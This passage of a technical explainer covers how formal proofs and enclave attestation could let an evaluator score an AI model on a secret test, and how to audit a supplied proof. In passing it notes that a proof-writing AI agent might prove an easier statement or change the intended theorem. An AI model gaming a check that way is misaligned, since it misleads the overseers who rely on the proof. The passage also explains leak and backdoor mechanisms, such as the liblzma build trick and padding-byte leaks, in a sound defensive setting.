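| GPU kernels | Rewrite a small, fixed set and prove it | Chatterjee and colleagues verified 11.4% of samples as they stood, but all 77 optimisation attempts | Compiler, constant-time behaviour |
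| Python and other CPU code | Confine | /CONFIDENTIAL and Deflection did this for smaller programs | Scale, threads |
| Closed kernel libraries | Replace, or else trust | The proofs cover only calls to them | Everything inside them |
| GPU driver and firmware, chips | Trust | No proof described so far includes a GPU | Everything |

For the 1,000-question test, removing the scheduler and the shared cache is the easiest option. The engine can answer one question at a time, padded to a fixed length, and start each one with an empty cache. This is less efficient than batching, but nobody is waiting for the result. A commercial service with many users needs that efficiency, which makes a verified scheduler like Vosti's worth its 65,000 lines of proof.

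Python is the hardest part to handle well. The interpreter and its libraries are large and change often, and some of the code generates further code. Vosti launches its kernels from Python code that Verus doesn't check. A rewrite is becoming more realistic, since according to OpenNET the October project also produced a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python. Until such an interpreter can run an inference engine, the parties can fix all the kernels in advance, as Vosti does by refusing any configuration outside its verified set. They can then confine the Python code so that its mistakes can make the answers wrong but can't send anything out.

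The GPU is the largest gap. Confinement checks on CPU code don't cover the GPU's writes, so the gate must keep its data where the GPU can't reach. Another approach is to check each GPU program before it runs. *WarpGuard* (2026), a paper on protecting GPU binaries and not the attestation proposal of the same name, cites Honeycomb, a 2023 system that secures GPU programs by static validation. Such validation would be the GPU counterpart of what /CONFIDENTIAL does for CPU code, but it wouldn't cover the driver or firmware.

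The parties could run a small model without a GPU, so that a CPU-based check could cover every instruction. Chrapek and colleagues found that running Llama 2 in a CPU enclave reduced throughput by less than 10% and raised the delay per token by less than 20%. The 7-billion-parameter model took well under 0.2 seconds per token, so even if the engine read every prompt one token at a time, 1,000 questions of 200 tokens would take at most about 11 hours.

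The host can watch a CPU's memory accesses far more easily than a GPU's, as the attack on inactive neurons showed, so constant-time code is essential for inference on CPUs. In tests, the 70-billion-parameter model did not fit in a single processor's memory and missed the 0.2-second target. For models that size or larger, the parties will in practice need GPUs and will have to trust NVIDIA's hardware, firmware and driver.

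## Tying a proof to the running binary and checking it

The evaluator can't look inside the remote machine. It has a theorem, which is usually about source code, and an attestation report, which contains a hash. Four steps connect them:

1. Someone translates the source code into the formal model that the theorem describes.
2. A compiler turns the same source code into a binary.
3. The host loads the binary into an enclave, and the hardware measures it.
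4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement.

In 2024, a maintainer of liblzma, a compression library found on most Linux systems, published two releases with a back door that did not appear in the readable C files. A build script in the release package extracted the back door from files that looked like test data and linked it into the compiled library. A proof about the C files would have remained true, but it would not have covered the back door.

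Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, have since proved 22 theorems about parts of this library. The proofs exposed undefined behaviour, which is code whose effect the C standard does not define, in how one decoder handles empty input. But the proofs are about a simplified form of C, so they could not detect another attack on the build.

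### When a correct compiler breaks the theorem

Even an honest, bug-free compiler can turn a secure program into a leaky one. Let out(P, x) be the set of outputs that program P may produce on input x. A compiler is correct if every output of the binary B is one that the source S allows:

out(B, x) ⊆ out(S, x).

If S allows exactly one output for each input, B has to produce that output, and noninterference carries over. For two inputs x and x′ that differ only in their secrets,

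out(B, x) = out(S, x) = out(S, x′) = out(B, x′).

The argument fails when the source leaves a choice open. Suppose the scoring program puts its result in this C structure, encrypts the whole structure and sends it to the model owner:

```
struct { char version; int score; } message;
```

Compilers usually leave three unused bytes after `version`, so that `score` starts at a multiple of four. C doesn't specify what those bytes contain. In practice they often hold whatever was in that memory before, which could be three letters of the answer key. The model owner decrypts the message and reads them. This program would pass a source-level proof that ignores the unused bytes or models them as zero.

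The argument also fails when the host sees or does something that the definition of compiler correctness leaves out. For example, the enclave program is safe at source level when it reads the upload's length once, keeps its own copy and checks that copy. But C compilers assume that ordinary memory changes only when the program changes it, so a compiler may discard the copy and read the length from host memory again after the check. Programmers can prevent this by marking the read as `volatile`.

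Compilers also delete code that overwrites a key before the program ends, because nothing reads the memory afterwards. They can undo constant-time code by replacing masks with branches.

### Builds and measurements that don't match the proof

The evaluator can connect source code to a hash by compiling the code and comparing the hash of the result with the one in the report. This works only if the same source always gives the same bytes. Build tools often record the time or a folder name, or process files in an order that varies, which changes the hash. The operating system in the 2026 double-blind pilot was not reproducible.

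If the proof is about the binary itself, the evaluator hashes the same bytes the theorem is about, so it doesn't matter how they were produced.

If the model owner refuses to hand over the binary, an enclave can check it, as in Deflection. *AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a service of this kind for several policies. Untrusted parties do the difficult verification work, and the trusted base contains only small programs that validate their answers.

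The measurement may also leave out something the proof depends on, because it covers only what the enclave contains at launch, and settings and weights often arrive later. If the scoring program reads the number of questions from a configuration file, a proof for 1,000 questions doesn't apply when the host supplies a file that sets the number to 1. The developers can compile the settings into the binary, or have the program add a hash of the file to the attestation report.

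The hash does not cover some enclave settings. On SGX, the hash is the same whether the host launches the enclave normally or in debug mode, which lets the host read the enclave's memory. The report records the mode in a separate field that the evaluator has to check.

The confidentiality theorem holds for any weights W the model owner uploads, but the score applies only to those weights. The owner could upload a safer model than the one it sells. To prevent this, the owner can publish a *commitment*, which is a hash of the weights and a secret random number. The enclave then checks the uploaded weights against the commitment.

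### Verified compilers

Proving the compiler correct, as researchers did for CompCert, can repair the link between source and binary. CompCert's proofs are in Rocq, whereas many recent program proofs are in Lean. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. With both proofs in one system, the parties could combine the program and compiler theorems into a single theorem about the binary.

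Another option is to leave the compiler unverified and check its output each time. seL4's developers verify the compiled kernel against its C code. They say their proofs therefore extend to the binary and rest on far fewer assumptions than proofs about a more abstract model. The confidentiality proofs and the binary verification are separate parts of seL4's repository, so a party that relies on both should ask how they connect for its processor.

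Rust programs are often verified by translating them into mathematical functions instead. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes Aeneas, a tool that does this in Lean. Programmers can then prove theorems about ordinary Rust code, but they must still trust the translator and the Rust compiler. The translated functions have no pointers or memory, so a theorem about them can't cover which addresses the program reads.

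Code that starts out in Lean can have a similar gap. AWS Clean Rooms uses SampCert, a verified program that generates random noise for differential privacy. According to Lean (2026), a custom extractor produces the deployed code instead of Lean's compiler, so the extractor has to be correct.

### Proofs about machine code

A proof about the binary removes the compiler from the trusted base but adds a formal model of the processor. If the model gives the wrong result for one instruction, the theorem may be false on the real chip. Developers can test the model by running the same instructions on the model and the chip and comparing the results. *LNSym*, a Lean simulator for 64-bit Arm programs, includes such tests, but its build skips them on other machines, so a reviewer who builds it on an Intel laptop could get a clean result without having tested the model.

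Nasrabadi (2025) presents CryptoBap, a framework for verifying security protocols directly on Arm and RISC-V machine code. The larger recent projects rely on AI agents to write the proofs.

### AlphaProof Code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published the most ambitious of these projects, in which Chaudhuri and colleagues proved security properties of libsignal's machine code. Libsignal is the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts Signal messages. The proofs cover how two people set up an encrypted session and how their keys change as they exchange messages. The ten theorems include *forward secrecy*, which keeps old messages safe if a key leaks later, and *post-compromise security*, which restores protection after an attacker has had temporary access to a device.

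The work had three stages:

1. **Specifications.** Researchers and AI models turned Signal's security goals into Lean statements. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that people reviewed every one.
2. **Proofs.** The team compiled libsignal with the standard Rust compiler for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. Agents then wrote proofs about the resulting instructions without human guidance.
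3. **Gatekeeping.** The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. An agent therefore could not finish sooner by proving an easier statement.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks. The theorems depend on about 26,000 lines that a reader has to trust. These contain the specifications and the model of the processor, which can be reused for other programs.

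Some of the proofs are *symbolic* and treat encryption as perfect. Others are *computational* and bound an efficient attacker's chance of success. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover only attackers without a quantum computer. A symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the initial handshake against a future quantum attacker.

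To test whether the method could detect known flaws, the team also put two old Signal bugs back into test copies of the program. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a Wired report that the buggy versions could not be verified. EconoTimes reports that the system proved each bug violated one of the symbolic theorems. This is a stronger result, because a failed proof attempt might mean only that the agents weren't good enough. The team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered.

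The verified binary is a small command-line program linked with libsignal, not the Signal app. The proofs leave out key generation, group chats, use on several devices, and side channels. They apply to the phone apps only if the apps run the same protocol code unchanged. Checking the binary's hash can't establish this because the apps are different binaries.

This is easier for an enclave program, because the parties can choose one binary, prove the theorem about it and then measure it. The scoring program also needs secure messages for its uploads, and this project suggests that a proof can cover the code that sends them. But the omission of key generation would matter here, because the security of the test data depends on the enclave generating its key pair properly.

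### What Zellic's x86 theorem assumes

The x86 proof that Leip announced for the security company Zellic in October 2026 also covers a binary, including the C library's startup code, memory allocation, input and output. The startup code is a large part of the work because it executes about ten times as many distinct instructions on x86 as a simpler C library's startup code does on RISC-V.

Every run that reaches the main program must end in a specified way. A run may crash or get stuck during startup, but the theorem still limits what it can do then, such as what it may print.

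Several assumptions would be unsafe for an enclave:

- **The processor is the specific model in the team's test machine.** An SGX host can misreport the processor's features, so the program might run a C library routine that the proof never examined.
- **Nothing outside the program interferes with it.** A hostile host can change the ordinary memory that an SGX enclave reads at any time.
- **Linux never refuses a request for memory.** On SGX, the operating system is part of the host and can refuse.

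A virtual-machine enclave contains its own copy of Linux, so in that case the last two assumptions concern software that the parties can measure. The project is a research preview, and the team did not design it for enclaves.

### Cerisier connects the hash to the conclusion

When the evaluator receives a report with a matching hash, it infers that the result came from the expected program, even though the host handled everything in between. That inference also needs a proof. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) gives a program logic for this step and proves it sound in Rocq. Earlier verification work covered only single components, such as the cryptography in the firmware.

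Their main example has three participants. A client wants the result of a computation. Untrusted code creates an enclave to do the work, and passes the signed result back. The client checks that the signing key belongs to an enclave with the expected hash, then checks the signature. The proof has three parts:

1. The enclave's code is known, so ordinary program logic can show that it signs only correct results. In the example, the correct result is always 42.
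2. A *universal contract* covers the untrusted code, whatever it does. If that code hands over a value with a valid signature from the listed enclave, the value has the property proved in the first part.
3. The client's code is also known. After both checks pass, the client can rely on the value being 42.

For the scoring program, the property would be that the signed number is the score of the uploaded model on the uploaded test. The same argument would then cover every possible host. Rousseau and colleagues also verify an application in which enclaves attest to each other and one with a trusted sensor.

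Rousseau and colleagues model a *capability* processor, on which every pointer carries a range and permissions that software can't forge. They believe the technique also applies to SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, which work differently. Their example uses attestation between programs on one machine, not over a network. The properties concern the values an enclave signs, which can be determined from single runs. A confidentiality theorem would need a version of the technique that compares two runs.

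### Checking a proof that someone else wrote

Suppose the model owner supplies both the scoring program and its proof, and the evaluator must decide whether to upload the test data. The owner may be careless or dishonest, and the proof may be millions of lines long.

The evaluator should rerun the checker on an isolated machine, because a Lean project can define its own syntax and commands, and building it runs code that the supplier wrote. The project should also specify the exact versions of its software. *PerMIT* (2026), a project on protecting the stored memory of AI agents, gives its Lean version, the exact revision of its mathematical library, and one command that repeats the check. The evaluator can also run an independent reimplementation of Lean's kernel in case the original has a bug.

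A proof on paper can't pass this test. In *Mechanized Noninterference for Gradual Security*, Chen and Siek (2022) found a flaw in Fennell and Thiemann's published 2013 noninterference proof for a language that checks some information flows before a program runs and others while it runs. The proof uses *erasure*, which replaces every secret with the same blank symbol •. A key lemma claims that when the original program takes a step, the erased program can take steps to reach the erased version of the same result.

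Chen and Siek found a one-line counterexample, a program that creates a public pointer to a secret value:

- The original program steps to a new public address, a. Because a is public, erasure leaves it as a.
- The erased program tries to create a pointer to •, and its rules give • instead of a.

The two results don't match, so the lemma is false. The proof therefore fails to rule out a leak, but this doesn't show that the language leaks.

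Letting the erased program choose an address too can fail, because erasure removes secret memory cells, so an address that is free in the erased program may be in use in the original. Chen and Siek instead separate public and secret memory, so that public addresses match in both versions, and erase any pointer into secret memory. They proved noninterference for a similar language in the proof checker Agda, which would have rejected the false lemma.

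Lean can print every axiom that a theorem depends on, which lets a reader check the proof for gaps and extra assumptions. Three axioms are standard, `sorryAx` means the proof has a gap, and any other axiom needs an explanation. *PerMIT* reports that its main theorems don't use `sorryAx`. It also lists what it does not formalise, including a federated protocol and all bounds on probabilities.

This list omits assumptions stated as conditions in the theorem itself, so the evaluator has to read those separately. For example, the liblzma theorems hold only if the caller meets certain conditions and other functions satisfy contracts that the proofs import.

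As *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) points out, a successful proof check doesn't show that an AI agent preserved the intended statement, or that the file it submitted is the one people later reviewed. To compare the theorem with the policy, the evaluator can write its own Lean version of the model owner's formula from the agreed policy and ask the supplier to prove that the supplied theorem implies it. The evaluator then has to read only its own formula and the definitions it depends on, such as what the program does when it sends a message.

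The evaluator should check the proof's observer against the real host by finding the part of the model that matches each thing the host can see or do on the chosen platform. Experts can miss something here, as AMD did with the page swap that VeriSMo's proof exposed.

A theorem of the form "if P, then Q" is vacuously true whenever P is impossible. To rule this out, the evaluator should ask for two different tests, with a proof that they meet all the theorem's conditions and that the program finishes on both. For a model that always answers A, the tests could have answer keys that begin "A, B" and "B, A" and are otherwise identical, so the model gets the same score on both.

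A common mistake is to commit to the weights by adding a plain hash of them to the policy's public facts, in a proof that assumes different inputs never give the same hash. Two runs with the same public facts must then have the same weights, so the evaluator's formula holds even for a program that sends out all of W. A commitment avoids this problem if the proof models it as a token independent of W.

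Zellic's theorem needs a similar test, since a program that always crashed during startup could satisfy much of it. The evaluator would want at least one run that reaches the main program. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) cites a 2001 paper on detecting such vacuous results in model checking, another form of automated verification.

**Plant known leaks.** The evaluator can change the program and ask the supplier to verify it again. Four changes would test different parts of the scoring proof:

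- Send `key[1]` instead of the count.
- Send the score before the last question.
- Send the questions, but only if the weights begin with a particular 16 bytes.
- Replace the branch-free comparison with `if a == key[i]`.

The third change tests whether the theorem covers every W. The fourth should make the proof fail only if the observer sees timing or branches, so a proof that still succeeds shows that the observer does not see them.

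Proof scripts often break after harmless edits, so a broken script is weak evidence that the altered program violates the theorem. The supplier should prove the violation, as with the restored Signal bugs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) uses a similar idea to generate test problems. One agent writes a property that should hold or one that should fail, and another must prove or refute it without changing its wording. The system also runs the Rust program and its Lean model on the same inputs and compares the outputs. An evaluator could do the same with the scoring program.

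The evaluator can use this table for the 1,000-question test:

| Question | Acceptable answer | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the proof check? | Yes, on the evaluator's own isolated machine and with a second kernel | The supplier sends only a log, or a modified checker |
| Which axioms does it use? | Lean's three standard ones, plus stated assumptions about encryption | `sorryAx`, or an axiom about the scoring program |
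| What may the model owner learn? | score(W, T), defined from the weights and test alone | "The value the program sends" |
| Which facts are public? | Number of questions, model architecture, padded upload lengths | The length of each question, or a plain hash of the test |
| What can the host do? | Change host memory and interrupt the enclave at any point | "Nothing interferes with the program" |
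| What can the host see? | Host memory, message lengths and times, branches and memory addresses | Only the program's output |
| What if the model owner runs the host? | A theorem about everything the two see together | Separate theorems, although the program uses random numbers |
| Can the theorem's conditions hold? | A proved example with two different tests, on which the program finishes | No example, or a theorem that an endless loop satisfies |
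| Does the proof reject planted leaks? | A proof that each altered program violates the theorem | An altered program passes, or the proof attempt times out |
| What object does the theorem describe? | The exact bytes of the binary, or source code with a verified compiler | Source code with an ordinary compiler |
| Does the attestation report match? | The evaluator computed the hash itself, and debug mode is off | The supplier provided the expected hash |
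| Where do the settings come from? | The measured binary | A file that the host supplies |
| What limits the number of runs? | A counter that the host can't roll back | A counter on the host's disk |
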